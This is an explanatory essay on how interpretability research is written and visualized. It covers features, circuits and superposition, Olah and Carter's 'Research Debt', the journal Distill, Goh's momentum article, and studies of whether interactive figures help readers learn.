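# Explanatory writing and visualization in interpretability research

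## What interpretability researchers need to show, and why they draw it

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes internally. Engineers don't write this computation themselves, because the network learns it during training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In the branch called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse engineer the computation, much as a programmer might work out what an undocumented program does by reading its machine code.

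Some of the best-known work in this branch appeared as long web articles that look unlike ordinary computer science papers. They are full of custom diagrams, many of them interactive, and were published first in the journal Distill (2017 to 2021) and then on Transformer Circuits, a site run by the AI company Anthropic. Their authors regard clear writing and drawing as part of the research, for reasons that have much to do with the objects they study.

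### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is a very large piece of arithmetic. Its basic part is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In many networks the unit passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Activity in the earlier unit excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. To train the network, researchers run it on many examples and adjust the weights slightly each time until the outputs are right. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with each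 input.

An image network takes a grid of pixel brightnesses as input and outputs a score for each possible label. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a unit that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge falls. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described how the 10 to 30 layers of such a network usually differ. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees.

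The transformer is the design behind today's language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network updates the list at every position. Ordinary units work on one position at a time, while attention copies information from earlier positions into later ones, in amounts the network recalculates for each text. In "The doctor took off her coat", attention can bring information about "doctor" to the position of "her". The network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

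A researcher can show what a unit in an image network responds to by printing a picture that contains it. It is harder to draw what a unit in a language model responds to, because it may be something with no obvious picture, such as legal phrasing or the second half of a rhyme.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Many image networks, for example, represent the presence of a wheel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a team at the AI company OpenAI, gives the standard account. It describes a feature as a function that assigns one number to each input and corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted mix of the units in one layer. If a wheel in the photograph reliably raises unit A by 2 and unit B by 1, the wheel feature is the direction (2, 1) in the space of those two units. In the simplest case,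 the mix contains a single unit. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who inspected language networks one unit at a time in 2015 and 2016 found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

The definition of a feature is not settled. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the notion "central yet elusive". They define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people have a matching concept. Olah and colleagues call a feature meaningful if it responds to a property that a person can put into words. Diagrams need labels, so they tend to show features that people can name.

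A circuit is a set of features, together with the weighted connections between them, that carries out a recognizable computation. Olah and colleagues found a simple example in InceptionV1, an image network from Google. One unit in a middle layer responds to cars. Its connections to earlier features make it activate strongly when there are wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part, as there are in most photographs of cars.

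### Why the findings do not fit in a table

A benchmark result, by comparison, fits in one cell of a table. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and the whole finding is a score. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, might get 95 percent right. Readers can compare that score with those of rival programs, and anyone who has the program and the test can check it. But the score leaves a lot out. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on radically different internal mechanisms.

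To report the car circuit, a researcher has to identify the units involved, give evidence that each one responds to what its label describes, show the weights that connect them, and give some reason for leaving out the rest of the network. In InceptionV1, even a single connection between two units is often a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. A reader can learn very little from 25 printed numbers, but when Olah and colleagues colored the weights between curve-detecting units by sign and size, the positive weights formed an arc in the shape of the curve that the later unit detects.

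Most of what researchers want to show is far larger than a 5 × 5 grid. Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, described this difficulty in an earlier blog post, *Visualizing MNIST* (2014). MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is 784 numbers, which makes it a point in a space of 784 dimensions, but people can picture only three. MNIST is small by the standards of the field, where thousands of dimensions are routine and millions are possible.

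Olah's post tried one method after another for flattening the 784 dimensions into two. One of them, multidimensional scaling, moves points around the page so as to minimize

C = Σ (d*ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where the sum runs over pairs of images, d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j in the original space and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the page. A perfect picture would bring C to zero. For data like these C stays above zero, because two dimensions do not have room for all the distances. Other methods give up on distances and try to keep neighbors together, which separates the digits into clearer clusters but distorts how far apart the clusters lie. Every flat picture of such a space is therefore wrong about something, and the person who draws it chooses what.

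A sequel, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), used this to argue for interactive figures. On a flattened map of several thousand words, the axes mean nothing, a dot's position doesn't tell the reader which word it is, and printing every label clutters the map. Olah concluded that readers need both an overview and a way to inspect individual points, and that for some data only an interactive figure offers both. In the same post, he mapped how an English-to-French translation network represented whole sentences and found that they were grouped mostly by their first word, a pattern that surprised the researchers and that a table of translation scores would not have revealed.

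### Units with several meanings

Many units also need more than one label. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether a subtle shared property might explain the mixture and found none. The unit responds to whiskers and, separately, to shiny car fronts. They call such units polysemantic. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which can't be considered individually.

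The leading explanation for why training would produce such a thing is that a network represents more features than it has units, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features, though this causes some interference between them. For example, in the layer after the car unit described above, the car feature is spread across several units that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same photograph.

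So the parts that are easy to point at, the units, are often the wrong parts to label, and the right parts are directions that a researcher first has to find. (Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features, are one way of looking for them.)

### No agreed test

After finding the directions, labeling them and drawing the circuit, a researcher still has to show that the drawing is faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that the field had no consensus on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate the results. Some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted experiments with users. Olah's team preferred to make small, falsifiable claims about particular networks, as in natural science, and defended qualitative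 evidence on those grounds.

The gap has not closed since. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists validating explanations without relying on a researcher's intuition as an unsolved problem. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counts the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems, and warns of explanations that are convincing stories imposed by people. Lee and colleagues want every claim to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They also repeat Leavitt and Morcos's criticism that heatmaps and similar visualizations often build intuition without making falsifiable claims.

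Researchers have proposed standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines. One goal it sketches is for researchers to express every claim as a set of nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes, so that software can recompute the scores. Barez and colleagues propose a separate evaluation framework with five dimensions. Researchers were still proposing frameworks in 2026, which is fairly good evidence that none had become the standard. In the meantime, readers have to judge an explanation largely by how its author presents it, so the writing and pictures can strongly influence their judgment.

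### Where the style came from

The idea that readers should be able to operate an article is older than this branch of research. The designer Bret Victor set it out in *Explorable Explanations* (Victor, 2011), an essay on what he called active reading. In one example, about a California ballot measure to fund state parks through an $18 charge on car registrations, the reader drags the $18 up or down and the text recalculates the parks' budget and the number of visits. In another, a reader can adjust an audio filter and discover that the formula in the text is only an approximation. Victor wanted readers to be able to find the author's mistakes. In a 2024 postscript he recommended Distill, but complained that almost all the articles now labelled "explorable" teach, whereas he had meant arguments that readers could rebut by changing the underlying model.

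The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen applied the idea to science. *Reinventing explanation* (Nielsen, 2014) explains Simpson's paradox, a statistical puzzle, through bar charts, an imaginary sitcom scene and a video game. The essay is explicitly about the explanations scientists use among themselves, not popularization. Nielsen also warned that visualization "is a means, not an end", having seen pictures of the paradox that made it harder to understand.

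Olah's early posts came directly out of this. The first on the subject, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), started from networks with so few dimensions that one can draw what they do. The acknowledgments in both *Visualizing MNIST* and *Visualizing Representations* credit Nielsen, and especially Nielsen's notes on Victor's work, with persuading Olah to take interactive visualization seriously. People read the posts, and someone seems to have taught from *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015), on a type of network that handles sequences, since a Stanford website hosts a copy.

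In June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues published the pictures that made the approach famous. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until an image network scored it highly as a chosen object, such as a banana, while keeping the image's statistics close to those of natural photographs. When they did this for dumbbells, the images included a muscular arm. The network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without a weightlifter, and the mistake was easy to see in the pictures. The team also took ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer detected in them, which turned clouds into birds and filled the sky with animals. Google released the code under the name DeepDream.

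### Understood, rightly trusted, built upon

Judging whether an article in this style worked means asking whether readers understood the finding, whether they were right to trust it, and whether others built on it. These questions need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test readers' understanding, for instance by asking them to predict what the network will do with a new input. They can test whether the explanation deserves trust by changing the network's weights or inputs and checking whether its behavior changes as the explanation implies. To learn whether others built on the work, they can look at what those people did next.

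Readers can understand a diagram perfectly even when it is wrong, and a clearer drawing would then only spread the mistake faster. In an invented example, a team studies a network that sorts photographs by room. Their published diagram has boxes labeled "kettle" and "stove", each with an arrow to a box labeled "kitchen". Readers understand it immediately. Asked what would happen if someone painted the kettle out of a photograph, nearly all of them correctly answer that the kitchen score would fall. The diagram passes this obvious test, but the "kettle" unit responds to any curved, shiny metal. Kettles happened to be the only such metal in the team's photographs, so every example they looked at fitted the label. Given a bathroom with chrome taps, the network leans toward "kitchen".

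Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem in machine translation. They imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and a unit that makes a network choose the Spanish masculine article "el". The unit could be detecting doctors, in which case the network is inferring gender from profession, or it could be detecting men, in which case the network is only carrying over a gender already given. Examples from the training data cannot show which it detects, however well they are visualized.

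Use by others also leaves the other two questions open. A second team could look for "kettle units" in ten more networks and cite the first team every time. DeepDream was used without understanding. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recall that DeepDream's released code "grew into a small art movement". The artists could make their pictures without having a view on what a layer computes.

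## The 2017 essay on research debt

Researchers have to understand a finding before they can extend it. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) argues that this takes far more work than it should, because researchers leave their ideas badly explained and half worked out. Chris Olah wrote most of the essay and Shan Carter illustrated it. It appeared in the new journal Distill and is the clearest statement of why researchers in this tradition spend so much time on writing and pictures.

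### The argument

The essay opens by comparing research to climbing a mountain. New researchers climb through everything that earlier people did and add a few stones at the top, so the next climber has farther to go. Mathematics now has so many steep peaks that nobody can climb them all. Olah and Carter disagree with the common view that this is a sign of progress and that the climb is a rite of passage. They compare outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks to paths and staircases, and argue that researchers could build many more of them. Without these, they write, the climb is "a mountain of debt".

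Research debt is named by analogy with technical debt, the programmers' term for the problems they create for later when they write software quickly rather than well. Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation, so everyone has to struggle with a bad one. Undigested ideas are still in their original rough form, without the right analogies and vocabulary. Bad abstractions and notation are early conventions that a field got stuck with, such as calling an object with extra electrons negative. Noise means there are more papers than anyone can easily filter or summarize. Olah and Carter thought that experts experience the debt mainly as noise. They blamed the noise partly on bad explanations, since a reader often has to work hard to get one simple sentence out of a paper, and partly on a system that rewards researchers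 for publishing a lot.

"Research Debt" uses the term "interpretive labor" for the effort of explaining and understanding ideas. Authors and readers can divide this labor in different ways. An author can explain an idea so carefully that readers never notice it was hard, or do the minimum and leave them to struggle. Research debt accumulates when nobody does this labor.

Olah and Carter also claim that a good explanation often transforms the idea, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. Arabic numerals are an older example than any in the essay. Multiplying 47 by 19 is much easier than multiplying XLVII by XIX, and few people would call the change of notation polish. If they are right, work on explanation is part of research, because it changes what researchers can think about easily.

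### The cost model

A footnote in the essay puts the tradeoff into a formula:

total effort = a + bN

Here a is the effort the author spends on explaining, b is the effort each reader needs to understand, and N is the number of readers. The author spends a only once, but the readers' total effort grows with their number. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours in total.

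By this reasoning, extra work on an explanation is worthwhile when it takes less effort than it saves all N readers combined. For example, another 50 hours of work on an article would be offset by saving one second for each of 180,000 readers, fifteen minutes for each of 200, or two and a half hours for each of 20.

The result assumes that an hour of the author's time counts the same as an hour of a reader's, and that saved seconds add up to something useful. Nobody can do much with one saved second, so the version with 200 readers is more convincing. The author also has to guess N before doing the work. Finally, the result assumes that b is roughly the same for every reader, but a page of background that saves a newcomer an hour may take every expert an extra minute to read.

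The formula also leaves out what readers learn. Readers of the invented kettle diagram would finish quickly with the wrong idea, and their speed would count as a saving. A clearer article might also attract people who would otherwise have skipped it. The added reading time would count as a loss, even though most authors would be very happy to have the extra readers.

### Who pays

Olah and Carter extend the model to a field in which everyone tries to understand everyone else. Each of *N* researchers spends *a* on writing and *b* on each of the *N* − 1 others, or *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) in total. In an invented field of 101 people, suppose each person has 500 hours a year for this. If each spends 100 hours on writing and 4 hours on each colleague's work, that uses all 500 hours, and the field can't grow unless people stop following one another. According to the essay, researchers protect themselves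 by specializing. If everyone instead spent 200 hours on writing, and this cut the reading time to 2 hours per colleague, the same 500 hours would support a field of 151.

These numbers also show why the debt persists. If only one of the 101 researchers puts in the extra 100 hours, the other 100 save 200 hours between them, and that researcher saves nothing. If everyone did it, each would spend 100 hours and save 200, but each person does best by leaving the work to the others.

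So the model gives authors as a group a good reason to explain more than they do. It does not settle who should provide the time or money, because the total in the formula is the same whether they come from the author, an employer, a funder, a journal, or the readers themselves, who might hire someone to rewrite other people's work.

Olah and Carter also report no measurements. The only actual figure in the essay is the readership of Olah's blog, and the second saved per reader is hypothetical. They don't estimate how far b falls for a given increase in a, and the whole calculation depends on that number.

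Some of b is also beyond any author's control. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that no teacher, book or video can lead people passively to a deep understanding, because they have to question the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. If so, an audience is unlikely to reach that understanding without noticing any difficulty. One could split b into the effort the subject requires and the effort bad exposition adds. Only the second part is clearly debt, but the mountain image treats nearly the whole climb as debt. A better abstraction may sometimes reduce the first part too, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

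### Why few people distill

Olah and Carter use the term "distillation" for the opposite of research debt, and they say that almost nobody does it. They think many people want to, but lack a career path, places to learn and role models, and have colleagues who do not regard distillation as a real research contribution. They also considered perverse incentives, such as the desire to make work look difficult, to hide that it is dull or impossible to reproduce, or to keep competitors from catching up, but in their experience most good researchers do not care much about such things.

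This is testimony from two people in one field, but mathematicians have since described something similar. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, says that mathematicians have always valued the first proof of a theorem most, certainly more than a beautiful exposition of a known one. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his last invited conference talk, after he had left academia for a machine-learning startup. He announced a new theorem in an informal remark on the final slide, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed any incentive for others to do so.

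DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, dispute this picture of their profession. They say that mathematicians regularly give their highest honors to conceptual synthesis and illuminating second proofs. Their example is the elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which Erdős and Selberg found half a century after the first proof. But a new proof by new methods is itself a discovery. The example shows that mathematicians reward a transformed idea when it takes the form of a theorem, and this is little help to someone who has only a better explanation.

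Olah and Carter rule out two easy remedies for research debt. One person writing a textbook has too little time to refine every idea from scratch, and non-experts can't do this work because it takes as much creativity and deep understanding as new research.

The second claim is probably too strong as a general rule. Lucy Keer, who had finished a physics thesis and left academia, welcomed the essay soon after it appeared in *Research debt, double distilled* (Keer, 2017). Keer agreed that distillers need different support, since they rework known material while others race to new results, but thought that even half-decent notes put online would help with a badly explained topic. In the comments, Keer admitted to losing interest in explaining an intuition once it had become obvious, and pointed to the website Better Explained, whose author started it while still a student. Someone who has just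 learned something may remember better than an expert what was hard about it. The essay's claim is more convincing for ideas that still need transforming.

### Cheap papers and cheap explanations

The essay's vocabulary caught on among AI safety researchers. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, quotes all four forms of debt and collects posts that try to reduce it. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, argues that explanation has fallen behind the growth in publication and proposes reusable interactive components that authors could embed in their articles. In the model's terms, these would lower a, the effort needed to produce an explanation of a given quality. Oderinwale also suggests that projects collect data on readers' comprehension, which would begin to supply the measurements that the essay lacks.

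Language models have since changed the effort required on both sides. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Three weeks earlier, Cohn had observed that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new and important ideas, but they are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, so those who could clean up these proofs have little reason to.

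DeMillo and Lipton argue that anyone who posts a result should have to demonstrate its significance, and they object that the release turns mathematicians into unpaid content moderators. Tao had warned that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more insightful ones. DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all. That seems excessive, since people can use a true theorem without following its proof. Cohn's position, that answers are useful but understanding is the main value, is easier to defend.

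Others are content to leave the work of interpretation to the community. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), which answer a declaration by 25 Fields medalists. Nguyen expects that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it does with some human proofs, and does not think this is necessarily a fault. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to interpret and synthesize AI-generated knowledge, and departments to give more weight to talks and discussion when they hire. Such a change in hiring might give distillers the career path that Olah and Carter found missing.

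The same models also explain papers on demand, which could lower b. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, reports finding them useful for explaining unfamiliar mathematics. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, uses them to summarize recent developments. These are personal accounts, and a reader who finds an explanation clear can still misunderstand the mathematics.

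Each reader also has to check an explanation that a model writes on demand. Idrissi says that the models still need considerable supervision, and asks two or three other models to look for errors in a promising argument before reading it critically. When an explanation is published, an author and a few reviewers can do much of this checking once for all its readers. Olah and Carter defined the debt partly as a lack of publicly digested ideas, which private conversations with a model do not remedy.

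Meanwhile there is more to read. Shah (2026), in *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading*, points out that generative AI has made text almost effortless to produce, while people's capacity to read it has not changed. Fluent prose also used to help readers filter. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag read 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables in a year and thought only one was pure AI slop, but *The unwritten and the unread*, his essay, finds that a paper's contribution becomes harder to judge as competent-sounding prose becomes easier to produce. If models halve the effort of reading a paper and double the number of papers, an expert who tries to follow the field has just as much work to do. Dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, notes that as long as a person has to understand the result, understanding limits the pace, however good the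 AI is.

### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. With the same total reviewing time, each paper would get less than half as much attention. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee says that AI tools let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worries that such authors could not answer basic questions about their work at the conference.

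The committee's remedies shift some of the interpretive labor back to authors. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission is public and carries its authors' names. According to STOC's call for papers, the committee gives substantial weight to exposition and may reject an opaque paper without a full review, because reviewers should not have to reconstruct its central ideas. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose any substantive use.

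Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not an AI-generated presentation. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which would total at least 555 hours for 1,665 papers, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

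A determined author could still rehearse a script that a model wrote, so a good talk is evidence of understanding but not proof. STOC will also keep the videos private, so they can help reviewers but will not lower b for anyone else. The committee calls the new rules experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027.

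## The journal Distill and whether interactive articles help readers

Olah and Carter's essay on research debt appeared in Distill, a free online machine learning journal that formally opened in 2017. The editors believed that researchers would produce more explanations, visualizations and interactive articles if institutions took them seriously as publications. So they started a journal with peer review and citable papers, and published its articles as web pages with interactive figures.

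### How Distill worked

Distill's editors asked authors for clear writing, carefully designed figures and results that readers could reproduce. They would not consider an article that was too close to something its authors had formally published elsewhere, because they didn't want the journal to look like a place for blog posts that accompany papers.

Distill's editors ran the journal much like a software project. Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a website that stores code and records every change. Reviewers posted their comments in the issue tracker, where programmers usually report bugs, so readers could follow the exchange between reviewers and author and see how a draft had developed. After publication, some readers proposed corrections in the same way.

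The editors also did much of the work on the articles. Few researchers had the design skills for this format, so the editors helped authors with diagrams and prose. Distill (2018) reported in an August review of its first year that this help could take 20 to 80 hours per article. All the editors were volunteers who did this on top of their research jobs.

Several articles came with notebooks, which are web pages of code that a reader can edit and run in the browser without installing anything. A notebook regenerated one of the article's figures, and a reader could change a line to see what would happen under other conditions. The editors hoped that readers would move gradually from reading to operating a diagram, then to running the code, and finally to experiments of their own. About 6,000 readers opened a notebook, or 3 percent of the roughly 200,000 who viewed the articles that linked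 to one. The editors counted only openings, so nobody knows how many of these readers ran anything new. Still, probably few research papers get 6,000 readers to open their code.

Distill had reached more than a million readers with only 12 papers. Those papers had an average of 23 citations on Google Scholar, which would have put it in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers that matter. One heavily cited paper could also skew the average. The 12 papers had about 276 citations in total, so a single paper with 150 would account for more than half.

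### An article about momentum

The editors' main example of what they wanted was Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017). It shows the style very clearly, though it is about how people train networks rather than what networks compute.

The basic training method, gradient descent, is like walking downhill in fog. At each step, the software works out which small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest, and makes it:

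w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here w is the list of weights, f is the error, ∇f is its slope and α is the step size. The method is slow in a long, narrow valley, because steps short enough to be safe across the valley make little progress along it. Momentum adds a memory of earlier steps:

z ← βz + ∇f(w)

w ← w − αz

If β is 0, this is plain gradient descent. If β is close to 1, each step mostly continues the previous ones, and teachers usually compare the result to a heavy ball rolling downhill. Goh thought this comparison was correct but left too much unexplained, such as the oscillations that momentum itself creates and the larger steps it allows.

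At the top of the article, the reader sees a contour map with the path that the algorithm takes across it. There is one slider for α and another for β, and the path changes as the reader moves them. To explain the changes, Goh analyzes a simple bowl-shaped error function. Any such bowl has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. Each direction has an eigenvalue, λ, which measures how sharply the bowl curves that way. At every step, gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a direction by

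1 − αλ

The next figure has three directions, with eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The reader changes the step size, α, and sees how much each direction contributes to the remaining error. At α = 1, the error in the steepest direction vanishes in one step, but the shallowest direction keeps 99 percent of its error. A larger α helps the shallowest direction, but above α = 2 the steepest direction overshoots by more each time, and its error grows without limit. The best compromise is about 1.98, where the steepest and shallowest directions each keep 98 percent of their error per step.

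So the speed of gradient descent depends on how different the directions are. Goh measures this with the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. With the best settings, the fraction of the error that remains after each step is, in the long run:

- without momentum: (κ − 1) / (κ + 1)
- with momentum: (√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1)

In the example, κ is 100, so each step leaves about 0.98 of the error without momentum and 0.82 with it. Cutting the error a hundredfold therefore takes about 230 steps without momentum and about 23 with it.

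A later figure lets the reader test a mathematical limit. Goh sets up a chain of 25 weights, all starting at zero. A target pulls on the first weight, and each of the others responds only to its neighbors. After one step only the first weight can have moved, after two steps only the first two, and so on. The figure plots the weights against the steps, and the weights that can't yet have moved form a triangle of zeros. The triangle stays the same whatever values the reader chooses for α and β. Goh then proves that, on problems like this one, no method from a broad family can improve on momentum's convergence rate, and the main step of the proof is the pattern the reader has already seen in the figure.

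Shan Carter completely redesigned many of Goh's interactive figures, and Chris Olah commented on everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations. An anonymous reviewer found two significant mistakes in the manuscript, and a reader later found another in an equation. At least one more seems to remain. When momentum makes a direction oscillate, the error in that direction shrinks by a factor of √β per step, but a footnote gives the factor as 2√β, which would make the error grow for any β above 1/4.

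### Interfaces to ideas

The editors made a general claim based on articles like this one: the best explanations are "interfaces to ideas", ways of thinking about a concept and interacting with it. They rejected the view that an explanation is polish added to an idea. For example, optimization researchers think of a training problem in terms of its spectrum of eigenvalues. They might teach a student this habit at a whiteboard, but they seldom put it in a paper. Readers can practice it by moving Goh's sliders.

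Building interactive figures can also improve an author's own understanding. According to Distill's editors, Goh discovered gaps in his thinking while building the figures, because momentum flattened the spectrum in surprising ways. They seem to have meant that momentum evens out how quickly the error shrinks in different directions. In the three-direction example, the best setting without momentum leaves 98, 80 and 98 percent of the error after each step. In the long run, the best setting with momentum leaves 82 percent after each step in all three directions, although their eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100.

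Andy Matuschak, who wrote an interactive textbook on quantum computing with Michael Nielsen, has objected that people invented the strongest representations to do research, not to communicate it. Physicists adopted Feynman diagrams, for example, because they made very long calculations manageable, and the diagrams only later became a standard way to teach the subject. If Matuschak is right, an author who looks for a good way to show a finished result is unlikely to find a powerful new representation. Readers might enjoy the figure even though nobody has had to rely on it to discover anything.

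Goh's article partly supports this objection. Mathematicians had used its most powerful representation, the split into eigenvectors, in their own work long before anyone added sliders to it. Goh did learn something from the sliders, but it corrected one author's incomplete understanding, and the editors did not present it as a new result.

The objection is weaker in interpretability, where researchers often need a picture before they can see their data. Olah's map of how a translation network grouped sentences surprised the people who made it. It helps to ask whether a figure's authors used it while they were still working out the answer.

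### What readers do with interactive figures

In 2020 Distill published a review of the evidence on whether interactive articles help readers, by Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and two colleagues. They collected over sixty interactive articles, mostly from journalism and education, and connected their techniques to research on learning. Much of the review reappears in Conlen's doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (2021).

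Some of these techniques have good evidence behind them. People remember material better if they take a quiz on it, especially if they then see the right answers. Readers also recall data better if they first draw their own guess at how a line on a chart continues. Hohman described this improvement as moderate in the Storybench interview *How interactive, visual storytelling helps readers better retain information*. But an article can have many sliders without readers having to guess or remember anything.

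The reviewers conceded that there was little evidence on whether interactive articles as a whole are effective. Large publishers do not like to share their data, and people may read differently in a laboratory. One of the few facts they could cite came from The New York Times, which had said that only a fraction of its readers interact with anything that isn't static and had suggested that designers move away from interactivity.

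Conlen, Kale and Heer collected better data by recording what readers did in three interactive articles. One taught musical rhythm, one taught guitar tuning, and one explained dimensionality reduction, the flattening of many dimensions into two, which Olah had written about in 2014. The table shows their results. The session counts include phone sessions, while the other figures are for desktop readers.

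| Article | Sessions | Median time | Reached the end | A central feature | A side feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* | 10,000 | 86 seconds | 73% | 75% used a rhythm wheel | 54% used a link that played a rhythm |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | 7,055 | 116 seconds | 76% | median of 4 artworks inspected | median of 0 uses of a slider |
| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | 55,193 | 78 seconds | 45% | median of 22 plucks of a string | 2% adjusted a demonstration of beat frequencies |

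These readers interacted much more than one would expect from the Times's remark. However, many had come from sites such as Reddit and Hacker News, knowing the article they were opening was interactive, so they were probably more willing to play than the average newspaper reader. They also interacted mostly with whatever the text was about. Nearly everyone who spent any time on the guitar article played the guitar, but few tried the more advanced controls.

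The article on dimensionality reduction is the closest of the three to Distill's subject. It included a slider that the authors wanted readers to adjust to see how a map of artworks changed, but most readers never touched it. Many of those who did moved it all the way to the other end, and only about 5 percent of readers went back and forth between the slider and the artworks. At the end of the article, readers had to click a button to see the details of other algorithms, and 41 percent of those who got that far didn't click. Authors who put an essential point behind a control should expect many readers to miss it.

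Half the desktop visits to the dimensionality reduction article lasted less than two minutes, which is not enough to learn much about three algorithms. Distill's editors did not report reading times, so many of their million readers may have looked at the first figure and left. Even detailed logs don't measure whether the people who stayed understood what they read.

### Do they learn more?

In *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?*, Rențea, Migut and Krijthe (2025) tested whether interactive figures help students learn. Their participants were 40 first-year computer science students who had not yet taken a machine learning course. They randomly gave half of them materials with interactive figures, and the other half the same text with still images from those figures. The materials covered gradient descent, the method that Goh's article starts from,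 and principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces the number of dimensions in a dataset while keeping as much of the variation as possible.

The students took the same test before and after studying. Rențea and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who went from 20 to 60 percent, for example, would have a gain of 0.5. For PCA, the average gain was 0.53 with interactive figures and 0.32 with still ones, a large difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). For gradient descent, the gains were 0.50 and 0.49. Interactive figures made no measurable difference to students' motivation on either topic.

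With 20 students in each group, the gradient descent result is imprecise. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with a true difference of about 0.17 in either direction, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Rențea and colleagues suggest that interaction may help more with abstract topics, since PCA relies on linear algebra that students find hard to picture. They also say they may have designed better figures for PCA. They cite an earlier experiment in electrical engineering in which more interactivity did not improve students' understanding of concepts and worsened their understanding of procedures.

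A larger experiment tested *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an interactive page that explains the transformer by running GPT-2, a small language model, in the reader's browser. Readers type in their own text, watch it pass through the network, and change settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next word. The researchers recruited people who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it, and randomly assigned each person to the tool, to a popular illustrated blog post or to a popular video series. The researchers cut material from the blog post and videos that was irrelevant to the comparison. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study, then took a closed-book quiz with seven multiple-choice questions.

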